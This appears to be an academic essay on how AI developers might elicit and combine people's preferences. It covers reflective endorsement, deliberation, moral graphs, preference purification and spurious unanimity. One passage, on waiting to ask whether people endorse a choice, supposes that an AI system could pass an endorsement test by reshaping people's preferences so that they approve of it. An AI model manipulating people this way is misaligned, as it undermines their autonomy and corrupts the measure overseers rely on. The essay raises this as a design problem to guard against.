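In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug, hate the craving and want to act on some other desire. Frankfurt contrasted this unwilling addict with a willing one, who is just as dependent but would try to restore the addiction if it faded. The willing addict endorses the desire in this sense, and a researcher could find that out by asking. But Frankfurt was explaining what makes a will someone's own, and he did not claim that a desire is good for whoever approves of it. A willing addict may approve only because of what the drug does to them, or because they have never heard about the risks.

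Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a more demanding test. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, and a desire counts as rational if it survives. If Marta takes the drug because she wrongly believes it protects her heart, her desire for it might fade. But a strong craving could survive however often she thought about the facts, and it would then count as rational.

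In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton asked instead what a fully informed and clear-thinking Marta would want the actual Marta to want. The informed Marta might not want the drug herself but still advise the actual Marta to keep taking a steady dose, because she knows how bad withdrawal would be. Harsanyi's true preferences are a similar idea. Nobody can interview the informed Marta, so any claim about what she would want is a prediction.

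The retrospective sense relies on a real but later Marta. *Constructive Alignment* turns it into a constraint on AI systems. Let *τ* be the whole course of events, including what the system did and how the person changed, and let *θ_T* be the person's preferences at the time *T* when they look back. A system's conduct is acceptable only if

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon,$$

where *D* measures the person's dissatisfaction with what happened and *ε* is the amount that the designers tolerate. Dissatisfaction is high if the person can see a readily available change that would have been better.

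The verdict in Marta's case then depends on *T*. Suppose she is content after one year, ill and full of regret after five, and recovered and at peace with her past after fifteen. A system that had helped her get the drug would pass at one year, fail at five and pass at fifteen. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges this dependence and mentions asking over a period rather than at one moment. It leaves open how to measure dissatisfaction and which parts of the past count as changeable.

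Waiting longer before asking people whether they endorse a choice would not help if the choice changes the standards they judge it by. For example, a man who joins a strict religious community might be grateful twenty years later because he judges his life by standards he learned there. If he had stayed away, he might have been just as grateful for that. Both lives pass the test, so it cannot show which is better. An AI system could also pass the test by changing people so that they approve of it.

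*Constructive Alignment* therefore also limits how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline, and forbids it from making the beliefs behind those preferences less accurate. However, a baseline of no intervention treats Marta's addiction as the normal course of events, and *Constructive Alignment* concedes that such a baseline is inadequate for addiction.

The methods researchers have tried give people some information and time, then record what they think at the end. The result is a stated preference given under better conditions than usual. It approximates what people would want if informed, but it cannot show what they will still support years later.

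### Group discussion

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had more time and information. Organisers survey a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing material, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. They then repeat the survey to record the same people's opinions after discussion.

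Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean used such polls in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013) to study whether discussion makes majority cycles less likely. It could do so without making people agree, as a small change to Arrow's example shows:

| Voter | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disarmament, cold war, hot war | Disarmament, cold war, hot war |
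| 2 | Cold war, hot war, disarmament | Cold war, hot war, disarmament |
| 3 | Hot war, disarmament, cold war | Hot war, cold war, disarmament |

The options lie on a line from disarmament through cold war to hot war. Voters 1 and 2 have single-peaked rankings, meaning that each has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Voter 3 prefers both ends to the middle, which is enough to produce a cycle. If discussion persuades voter 3 that cold war is at least closer to hot war than disarmament is, cold war beats each of the others by two votes to one, even though the three voters still have different favourites.

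List and his colleagues measured the largest share of people whose rankings fit one common line. In this example, that share rises from two-thirds to all. They found that it tended to increase during deliberative polls, especially on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have learned more. Agreement did not generally increase, so discussion can make majority rule work better even when people still want different things.

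However, a shared line may come from the organisers. If the briefing material orders the options from cautious to bold, participants may learn to rank them along that line and stop thinking about considerations unrelated to it, such as who pays.

Deliberation is also slow and hard to run with large numbers of people. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues describe the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each participant writes an opinion on a social or political issue. The machine drafts statements that the whole group might endorse, participants criticise them, and the machine revises them.

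The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The statements also gave dissenting opinions a prominent place. Many participants changed their views afterwards, and groups moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues report that groups whose members only shared their opinions did not become less divided, so the mediation seems to have contributed to this change.

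It is less clear that participants ended up with better-considered views. Tessler and colleagues designed the machine to maximise the group's approval of its statements. People can approve of a vague statement because each reads it differently, and good writing can persuade them regardless of the argument. The machine also produces a text for the group rather than a ranking for each member, so a procedure that aggregates individual preferences would have to collect them separately.

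AI can assist a conversation without changing people's positions. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial in which one person in a divisive online conversation had an assistant that suggested messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents speak, but their policy positions stayed the same. The results may differ from the Habermas Machine's because this assistant wasn't designed to find a statement that everyone could accept.

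The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that, despite much speculation, researchers have done relatively little to test how well language models support deliberation. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* says that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation. Someone who edits an AI's draft may never have to talk to the person who disagrees with them.

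### Asking which values are wiser

Moral graph elicitation collects people's judgments about how one value improves on another. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried it with 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three messages a chatbot might receive: one from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion and asked what to do, one from the parent of a boy who refused to do his homework, and a question about what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

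GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. It steered them away from slogans and towards what they pay attention to when making such choices. Someone who began with "pro-choice" might end up with a card about helping the girl decide for herself without pushing an agenda. In the trial, 97% of participants arrived at a card.

Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a fictional person moved from one card's value to another's, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call a new value wiser in a given situation if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one there, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against other concerns. If most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the move became an arrow in the graph. The finished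 graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the median participant took 15 minutes.

Klingefjord and colleagues found the winning values with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. Suppose 60 people judge value A wiser than B, and 10 others judge D wiser than A. Counting votes would put A first, but PageRank passes A's support on to D, so D can come first with fewer votes. This is like asking everyone to name the wisest person they know, then asking those people the same question.

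Klingefjord and colleagues argue that this allows expertise to rise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. In the 60 interviews where the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". It climbed the PageRank list as more arrows came in but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This evidence covers only one value on one topic, and that value came up in 22% of the 60 interviews. Calling these participants the experts is also a judgment, which an opponent of abortion might not share.

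In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed people where their own value had ended up in the graph, next to one that others found wiser and one that others found less wise, and 89% considered the position fair. That comes closer to a test of endorsement than most studies do. But people gave these answers straight after taking part, and they were judging the graph rather than the behaviour of a model that followed it.

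Klingefjord and colleagues present the graph as an alternative to aggregation because, they argue, averaging or voting would ignore context and moral learning. But the graph still combines many people's judgments into one ranking, so it both obtains preferences and aggregates them. A participant whose value ranks lower may consider the result fair without having changed their mind.

They had not yet trained a model on the graph. All three later co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which describes methods of this general kind as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

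### A separate model for each person

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, kept people's preferences apart, so that a developer could combine them openly later. Their system shows a person a varied set of examples of an AI agent's behaviour, and the person says what is right or wrong with each. A language model then guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others they might consider. The person responds, and can revise their earlier answers. After that, the system asks about the case it finds hardest to predict, the one with the highest

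$$U = 1 - |p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}|.$$

If the language model gives one case a 90% chance of approval and another 55%, *U* is 0.2 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so the model asks about the second. It then uses the whole conversation to predict how that person would judge new cases, so it serves as a personal reward model.

In one study, 21 people defined "respectful" behaviour for an agent that gathers apples among other agents' orchards. In another, 9 people decided dilemmas adapted from the Moral Machine. All of them then labelled 50 cases, and Blair and colleagues checked how well several kinds of model predicted the labels:

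| Model | Respect | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Personal model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Personal model with explained examples but no dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| One small neural network for everybody | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. Both language-model methods used only four examples per person for respect and six for the dilemmas, while the neural networks used 30.

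Participants disagreed a lot about respect. They relied on 12 different features between them, and only one pair used exactly the same set, which explains why a single network for everybody did no better than chance. Participants agreed more about the car dilemmas, where ordinary training on more examples easily beat the reflective method. Reflection therefore seems most useful when people differ and data are scarce, though two small groups from one university can't establish this firmly.

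The gain from dialogue could also have come from changes in participants' views. Participants labelled the test cases after talking to the system, and Blair and colleagues report that its suggestions led several of them to revise what they meant by respect. A model given the conversation will predict such people's labels better whether the dialogue helped them express a view they already had or gave them a new one. To distinguish these effects, a researcher could have people label cases before the dialogue and again some weeks after it.

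### Predicting the end of reflection

In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which a very powerful AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The prediction also assumes that people had "grown up farther together", so it covers what they would learn from one another. The AI would use everything it could learn about people to predict these wishes, which nobody has yet expressed. It would act where the wishes converge and hold back where they conflict.

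The proposal deals with some of Marta's problems, since it would correct her false beliefs and consider whether she wants to be the kind of person who takes the drug. But it combines several meanings of endorsement that can conflict. Marta might want to quit if she knew more, but she might be even more relaxed about the habit if she were the person she wishes she were. The instruction to predict both does not specify how to weigh them.

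Klingefjord and colleagues object that it is unclear how an AI would do any of this, and that the approach treats people as black boxes whose wishes the AI infers from outside. If the AI misjudged them, nobody could trace the mistake to a particular value or person. They prefer to write down what people care about in a moral graph, which is easier to inspect. But the graph covers only what people can already recognise as wise, and they admit that it may do poorly in situations unlike any humans have faced.

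### Who and what steers the reflection

The same person can reach different conclusions on reflection, depending on the order in which they hear the arguments. Suppose someone tends to adopt the first good argument they hear and judge later ones by it. If they hear about privacy first, they may want an assistant that forgets every conversation, and if they hear about convenience first, they may want one that remembers everything. They could be equally well informed in both cases and stand by either answer. Organisers can randomise the order, but the totals then depend on the mix of orders, as they do with randomised wording. Randomising is still worthwhile because it shows how much the order matters.

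The designers also decide what counts as a good answer. In moral graph elicitation, a participant who begins with "Abortion is murder" has to keep talking until they express something that counts as a value under the method. Klingefjord and colleagues found that people with more ideological opening messages felt as well represented by their final values as other participants did, which is some evidence that the interviewer was not misreading them. But someone who thinks the rule itself is what matters cannot put it in the graph. Part of the resulting agreement on abortion may come from leaving such rules out.

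Klingefjord and colleagues did this work with support from OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which in 2023 paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the programme and found that the projects shared several mostly unspoken assumptions. They suggest that other forms of participation might come from outside the technology industry.

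An AI that guides people's reflection can also influence what they endorse. In the moral graph study, GPT-4 wrote stories meant to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the model could affect the result, and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by showing some participants a story that leads from value A to value B and others an equally good story that leads from B to A. If both groups saw an improvement, the arrows in the graph would reflect GPT-4's writing more than any gain in wisdom.

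Prediction removes the need for a guide but makes errors harder to find. Researchers can test predictions about short periods of reflection, for example by having an AI forecast each participant's final answers in a deliberative poll and comparing the forecasts with the actual answers. They can't do this for a lifetime of perfect reflection. Asking people whether they accept the prediction isn't a reliable test either, because a rejection can always be blamed on too little reflection, and people may accept the prediction simply because they trust the system.

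### The dispute over purified preferences

All these methods assume that people have underlying preferences that better thinking can uncover. Behavioural economists often make the same assumption in preference purification, where they treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to infer what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Edelman and colleagues object that this requires outside value judgments, because someone has to decide what counts as full information. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, go further, arguing that a person may have no purified preference at all.

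An irrelevant detail can change what people choose. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students who were choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which price is the mistake. In another experiment, workers chose a snack for the following week and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. This inconsistency doesn't show whether an apple or a Mars bar is the right choice, either.

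Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain errors, such as paying more for exactly the same electricity, where price provides an objective standard. For mugs and snacks, purification has to assume that each person contains an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts them. They argue that psychology does not support this assumption.

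To test the idea, they imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. They then give him unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control, and call the result SuperReasoner. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he still has Joe's feelings, and there may be no formula for how much health a given pleasure is worth. If reasoning doesn't settle the question, he breaks no rule by taking whichever item catches his eye. His choice would then depend on the display, just as Joe's does. SuperReasoner could force himself to be consistent by ranking the two arbitrarily, but he would be inventing a preference rather than finding one that Joe already had.

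The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose earlier defence of purification was one of their targets, replied in *On the Econ within* (2016) that purification does not need an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, these facts about the actual Joe support the conclusion that he would prefer fruit if he were thinking clearly. Hausman also treats preferences as evidence of what is good for a person, rather than equating welfare with satisfying preferences. On that view, it makes sense to discount the evidence when the person was confused.

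Infante and colleagues, in their rejoinder *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), answer that Joe's regret depends on the situation too. When he is in front of a mirror and not hungry, he regrets eating the cake. In the cafeteria, he might have regretted bringing too little money to buy it. He cares about health and looks, but also about small pleasures, and he thinks a person can be too strict with himself. Asking Joe which situation shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when he gives it. This is a problem for retrospective endorsement as well, since people usually look back on their choices in situations like Joe's at the mirror.

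A later defence of purification replaces the inner agent with structural rationality, an idea that the philosopher John Broome developed. Structural rationality concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, however they arose. Joe's purified preferences are then those of an imaginary Joe whose attitudes fit together but are otherwise as close as possible to the real Joe's. If Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and believes that the choice is up to him, his intention to take the cake doesn't fit, and changing that one intention makes him consistent.

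This answers the psychological objection, because it describes a standard rather than a hidden part of the mind. But Joe could also become consistent by giving up his intention to stay healthy, which is also a single change. The defence breaks such ties using common knowledge about what is good for people, such as the fact that health usually is. That is reasonable if purified preferences are only evidence about welfare, as Hausman holds. It is less helpful for correcting people's choices purely by their own standards, since the common knowledge comes from outside those standards.

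Structural rationality also gives no reason to correct Joe as the rejoinder describes him. If he intends to eat healthily most of the time and have an occasional treat, his attitudes are already consistent whichever food he chooses. Ana could be in the same position with her AI assistant. She might endorse Challenge when looking back on a bad decision, and Agree when she is worn out and needs encouragement to finish something. A developer who asks her only once would record one of these preferences as her considered view, even though she endorses it only some of the time.

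## Arguments over which layer should count

Even if Ana's developer knew all her preferences, on every layer and in every mood, the developer would still have to decide which of them to use. Each layer has a short, reasonable argument in its favour, and numbering the premises makes it easier to see where people disagree.

### The case for revealed preferences

1. Choices cost the chooser something, so they show what a person will give up to get what they want.
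2. Records of choices are plentiful.
3. Following people's choices overrules nobody's judgment.

Therefore, an aggregation procedure should use revealed preferences.

The premise that choosing means giving something up is true of buying a car but barely true of clicking a link. Even when a choice does have a downside, the harm may come later or fall on someone else. The owner of the smart pantry may not notice the effects of the Doritos until the next blood test, and someone who buys a car designed to protect its passengers first makes the roads more dangerous for others. A large sacrifice also shows only how much the person wanted something at the time, as when an addict gives up a great deal for a drug.

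A large amount of behavioural data averages out random errors but not systematic ones. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) includes among the systematic errors biases from who is in the sample and from unrecorded influences. For example, a company with a billion clicks still knows little about the people who left its platform in disgust. Gabriel adds that behaviour is reliable evidence only about choices people face in real life. Emergencies are among the cases that matter most, but they are rare and so provide little behaviour to learn from.

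The third premise is probably the most attractive because, if true, it would keep the developer's own values out. But somebody has to decide what the behaviour means. When X's algorithm treats an angry reply as a strong sign of interest, it relies on its designers' interpretation, which the user might reject. A developer who follows someone's habits over their written instructions is overruling one of that person's judgments in favour of another.

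Gabriel accepts that revealed preferences would help an AI system react in real time and avoid doing things that no one wants. But he sees no clear reason why they should have authority over what the system does, since satisfying them is at best a weak proxy for happiness or autonomy. He raises three moral problems. First, people prefer things that harm them, whether from ignorance, addiction, neglect of the future or a wish to hurt themselves. Second, they have preferences, some of them malicious, about how others live, including others' sexuality. A system that counts these automatically can restrict other people's freedom. Third, people who have had few opportunities may come to want less than they deserve.

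Some of these problems also affect the other layers. A survey would also pick up hostility to other people's private lives, possibly more of it, because researchers can ask directly about things that people rarely get a chance to act on. Better information would not remove malice either. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that someone can know all the facts, reason well about means, and still aim at anything, including harm to others. Preferences about other people's conduct are therefore a reason to limit what a procedure counts, whichever layer it uses, rather than to switch layers.

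### The case for stated preferences

1. People can say what they prefer among outcomes that nobody has yet faced.
2. They can speak as citizens about rules for everyone, and not only as consumers about what they want for themselves.
3. Many decisions about AI involve new situations and shared rules.

Therefore, an aggregation procedure should use stated preferences.

People can answer questions about situations they have never faced, but they may not notice what their answers imply. As a warning, Gabriel gives the example of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, including his food. A system that understood what he meant would have checked whether he wanted to eat. Understanding what people mean would help those who express a clear intention badly, but not those who made up an answer on the spot or whose intention rests on a mistake.

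Individual behaviour cannot show everything people want for society as citizens. A student can't leave TikTok on everyone else's behalf, and a driver can't buy a traffic law. Both can vote, but people may vote strategically, so a vote may not match the voter's preferences. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, notes that people can elect a candidate unanimously for strategic reasons. Suppose half the voters want W and dread Z, while the other half want Z and dread W. If they all vote for X to block the candidate they dread, X wins unanimously even though every voter prefers someone else.

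Mongin argues that such a result can still be legitimate, because in a democracy the people's decision has authority whether or not it matches their preferences. A vote can therefore authorise a rule without measuring what people want. When OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people and then chose which proposals to adopt, it learned about their preferences, but the participants had not authorised anything. A developer who defends a rule by citing "what the public said" should make clear whether it means that the public authorised the rule or that the public prefers it.

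The last premise applies to only some of developers' decisions. They may need a common rule for whether an assistant should help with erotica or describe a political controversy neutrally, but they can set its tone and the length of its answers separately for each user.

### The case for endorsed preferences

1. People disown some of their own choices as mistakes.
2. Following a choice that the chooser disowns does them no service.
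3. It is possible to find out what people would endorse without substituting somebody else's values for theirs.

Therefore, an aggregation procedure should use reflectively endorsed preferences.

People disown some choices, as when some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. But they don't disown most choices, and even a person who regrets a choice may have no settled view of what they should have done instead, as the dispute over purified preferences showed. Justice Everywhere's *Which Option is Best for Me?* suitably limits its proposal to self-control problems that the person acknowledges, where it would use preferences based on the person's values. It also judges whole patterns of consumption rather than single choices. Eating one dessert is compatible with valuing your health, but eating dessert every day for a year is harder to reconcile with it.

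Whether correcting a choice serves the chooser depends on what the mistake was. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, distinguishes people's ends from the means they choose. Someone who wants to go to Leeds but boards the London train has made a mistake by their own standards, and correcting it doesn't question where they want to go. Thoma calls this means paternalism and is not sure it is acceptable. Liberals usually defer to people's ends even when those ends may be bad for them, so they need to explain why they wouldn't also defer to people's choice of means.

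Even if most people on the wrong train would be grateful to learn of it, that is a reason to tell them and let them decide. It is less clearly a reason to act on the corrected preference without asking. A developer with millions of users can't ask each of them, so it will be tempted to act without doing so.

The final premise faces a difficulty even when the correction only adds information. Thoma imagines a person who has absorbed all publicly available information and so no longer wants to read or learn. We can't infer from that person's preferences whether the actual, ignorant person should pick up a book. Railton's test avoids this problem by using the informed self's advice, but someone has to predict that advice, and Gabriel observes that correcting preferences this way filters what people actually express.

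*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) replies to five objections, including the charge that such theories make dubious normative commitments. It concludes that economists are justified in relying on informed preferences, but allows that significant conceptual and practical challenges may remain. The practical challenges matter most to a developer, because a sound theory of welfare does not supply the data needed to apply it.

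### Preferences about what?

Even within the same layer, people may be answering different questions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of preference that developers tend to conflate. *Welfare preferences* concern only how an outcome affects the person who holds them. *All-things-considered preferences* also include the person's moral and social concerns. *Elicited preferences* are whatever a particular method of asking captures, which could be either of the other two or something else.

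In their example, a developer asks users whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can produce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. If the aim is to maximise users' immediate welfare, counting these answers equally seems reasonable. But some of these users may also object to such a model on legal or moral grounds. The developer didn't ask about that, so the answers don't show that users want the model all things considered.

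Ratings of harmfulness are even further from welfare, because raters judge the answer against a standard. If most raters fail to recognise an antisemitic trope, giving everyone's rating equal weight will teach the model to treat the trope as harmless. The total would accurately reflect the raters' opinions but be a poor guide to the harm.

Adding such answers can produce a number that measures nothing in particular. Suppose a developer can add either captions, worth 3 points to Una, or a voice mode, worth 4 points to Vic. Nobody else would use either feature. But Una has two friends who care half as much about her gains as about their own, so all things considered, each of them values the captions at 1.5 points.

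| How Una's friends understand the question | Captions | Voice mode | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both think of their own welfare | 3 | 4 | Voice mode |
| Both consider all things | 6 | 4 | Captions |
| One thinks of their own welfare, the other considers all things | 4.5 | 4 | Captions |

The 3 in the top row is the total gain in welfare from captions. The 6 is the total of what people favour on the whole, though it counts Una's gain twice because she has friends. Both totals have a clear meaning, whether or not they are a good basis for decisions. The 4.5 depends on how one friend happened to read the question, and it measures neither total welfare nor total considered support. If the other friend is thinking only of their own welfare, the winner also depends on how the first friend read the question.

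Like Arrow's distinction between tastes and values, this distinction applies within each layer, so choosing a layer doesn't settle what to add up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend treating elicited preferences as information about what we care about, rather than as the thing we care about. A developer could then use mixed data to estimate welfare, for instance by removing the 1.5 points that a friend gave on Una's behalf. But the developer would need to know which question each person was answering, and most datasets don't record that.

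### Agreement based on conflicting beliefs

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a counterexample to the unanimity principle, which seems to avoid these difficulties because there is no conflict to settle if everyone prefers x to y. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel that one will win and the other will not survive, although either could back down.

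| Outcome | First man's utility | Second man's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man wins | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| No duel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second man wins | −5 | 1 | −4 |

A man who thinks he will win with probability *p* prefers to fight if

$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\times(-5) > 0,$$

which means that *p* must be above 5/6, or about 83%. Each man is at least 85% sure that he will win. At exactly 85%, each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 from the duel, which beats the 0 he would get from staying at home.

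Both men prefer a duel to no duel, so the unanimity principle requires the collective ranking to put the duel first. But their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 170%, so at least one of them is badly wrong. If they agreed on the odds, at least one would back down. Their shared preference is a case of spurious unanimity, because it rests on conflicting beliefs and would disappear if those beliefs were corrected.

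An AI developer could meet the same pattern. Supporters of two rival parties might all want an assistant that tells undecided voters which party's programme the evidence favours. Each side is confident that the assistant will recommend its own party, and would rather have no such assistant than one that recommends its rival. A survey would find unanimous support for the feature, but after launch the supporters of the party it didn't recommend, about half of those surveyed, would wish it had never existed.

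Mongin, who introduced the term "spurious unanimity" in a 1997 draft of his paper, argues that such agreement carries little weight because the fact that people prefer something is not in itself a reason for a planner to choose it. The planner has to look at why they prefer it, and can't accept all their reasons when those reasons contradict each other. His example is a bridge from a poor, traditional country to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect it to end their old way of life. The others want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience while leaving their way of life intact. A planner who builds the bridge because everyone wants it ignores the fact that one group will be disappointed. The planner might still have a good reason to build it, but would have to decide what the bridge is likely to do and whether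 that is desirable.

This weakens the unanimity principle most for uninformed preferences. Choices and survey answers depend partly on people's beliefs, so no one can tell from a record of choices alone whether a case is like the duel or whether everyone wants the same thing for the same reason. Better information would help if it brought people's beliefs together. Reflection alone may not be enough, since Mongin assumes that the people in his examples are already ideally reflective and still assign different probabilities.

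He also argues that agreement can lack force even when nobody is uncertain. In a variant, everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. Cynics welcome the end of the traditional way of life but dislike the convenience for the poor, because they fear that the poor will demand a say in politics. Sentimentalists have the opposite view of both effects. Each group supports the bridge because the effect it likes outweighs the one it dislikes.

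This is less persuasive than the duel. Suppose each group gives 5 points to the effect it likes and −2 to the other. Everyone gains 3 points on balance and gets exactly what they expected. People who trade coffee for tea also have opposite reasons, and nobody thinks their agreement is suspect. A planner who objected to the cynics' motive would be objecting to counting such motives at all, not to acting on agreement.

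### What defenders of unanimity answer

Some defenders accept the duel example and narrow the principle. The version that Gilboa and colleagues propose covers only options whose outcomes everyone considers equally likely. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the collective ranking must be too. They prove that this holds exactly when the collective utility function and the collective probabilities are both weighted sums of those of individuals:

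$$u_0 = \sum_i a_i u_i, \qquad P_0 = \sum_i b_i P_i.$$

If both men in the duel get equal weight and each is 85% sure of winning, the collective estimate gives each a 50% chance. At those odds the duel is worth −2 to each man, so the procedure ranks it below no duel.

The result matters because Mongin had shown that the unrestricted principle causes serious problems. When people differ in both beliefs and values, a planner who follows the standard theory of rational choice and always respects unanimous preferences ends up adopting one person's beliefs or values. Under the stronger version of the principle, no such planner can exist. In the duel, for example, adding the two men's utilities with equal weight gives a total of −4 whatever the planner believes about the odds, so the planner has to reject what both men prefer.

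Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest a different restriction. Because beliefs can be wrong in a way that tastes cannot, they would count a unanimous preference only if some shared belief would justify it for everyone. Trading coffee for tea passes this test, but the duel fails because no single estimate gives both men a chance above 5/6. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses another approach, which respects unanimity when people have the same tastes over the relevant outcomes.

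People can share a belief and all be wrong, even when each has reasoned perfectly. Mongin shows this with an urn of mostly black balls, with, say, 10% white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each then judges whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Each knows there is a 90% chance that the other drew black, so a person who drew white gives "odd" a 90% chance, and a person who drew black gives "even" a 90% chance. If both drew white, both believe the total is probably odd, but it is two.

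Suppose both answer "odd". An observer who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white, so the total is two, which is even. The two people agree on the probability, yet the observer should be certain that they are wrong. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this problem "complementary ignorance" and notes that the restriction to shared probabilities does not prevent it. Letting the two people hear each other's answers would prevent it, because each would realise that the other had drawn white and switch to "even". This is a good reason to let people share what they know before an aggregation procedure counts their preferences, even if discussion doesn't change anyone's values.

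Other defenders keep the principle as it is. In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) considers two investors who trade only because they disagree about the future, and who both know this. He asks whether society should ever try to stop them if their trades harm nobody else. He also doubts that regulators could reliably distinguish these trades from useful ones, such as those that insure against a loss.

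*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* makes a more formal argument. It assumes that a regulator doesn't object to trades between people with identical beliefs. It also assumes that a regulator who accepts several unrelated trades of that kind separately must accept them together, and that one who accepts two unrelated trades together must accept each separately. The only policy that meets all of these seemingly mild conditions is never to intervene.

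These are good arguments against banning agreements between consenting adults, but they don't show that a planner should treat such an agreement as evidence that the outcome is good. Gilboa and colleagues say they are arguing only against society using the men's unanimity to justify the duel, not against the duel taking place. An AI developer choosing a rule for everyone has to justify it, and so is more like the planner than the regulator.

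In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) keep the principle and work out what it would require of an AI system. They explain that Harsanyi's argument for fixed weights assumes that people have the same beliefs. Suppose their beliefs differ, and the system never passes up a chance to make one person better off, by that person's own estimate, without making another worse off. It then has to shift weight over time towards whoever predicted events better. If two people start with equal weight, and one gave an 80% chance to something that then happened while the other gave it 20%, their weights would then be in a ratio of 4 to 1.

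Both would accept this arrangement in advance because each expects to be the better forecaster, which is also why the two gentlemen accept the duel. It may be fair between business partners who understand the bet, but it would be harder to defend for a public system, where people with poor information would gradually lose their say over outcomes that still affect them.

### Opportunities instead of corrected preferences

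The economist Robert Sugden, a critic of preference purification, wants to stop ranking outcomes by people's preferences. According to Thoma, his opportunity criterion, defended in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), ranks sets of options instead. Under this criterion, a person is better off if they gain options and lose none. Someone who could choose only fruit and can now choose fruit or cake has more opportunity, even if they would regret the cake or their choice depends on how the food is displayed.

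Sugden's reasons are partly political. He thinks economists should address their advice to citizens rather than to a planner acting on their behalf, and should be able to show each citizen that a proposal is in their interests. He argues that everyone can see a larger set of options as in their continuing interests, even if their preferences change with context.

An AI developer could apply this by letting Ana, Ben and Chloe each switch between Agree, Neutral and Challenge whenever they like. Each would have more options than under any shared setting, and nobody would need to work out what Ana really wants. But the criterion doesn't rank a menu of fruit and cake against a menu of fruit and yoghurt, because neither contains the other. It also gives little guidance when one rule has to apply to everybody, which is when aggregation is needed most.

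Extra options can even leave everyone worse off. Suppose residents of the town of self-driving cars at first have only the Impartial setting, and then a manufacturer offers Protective as well. They all switch, and everyone's risk goes up. Sugden could reply that they have also lost the option of living among Impartial cars, so their opportunities have not simply grown. That is a fair reply, but it means someone has to decide how to describe people's options before applying the criterion.

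Thoma agrees with much of Sugden's criticism of corrected preferences but denies that it justifies giving up on ranking options. She defends an approach by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in which an analyst first discards choices that clearly resulted from misunderstanding the options, then ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If Joe picks cake or fruit depending on how they are displayed, the analyst leaves the two unranked, but if he always chooses either of them over a stale roll, the analyst ranks both above the roll.

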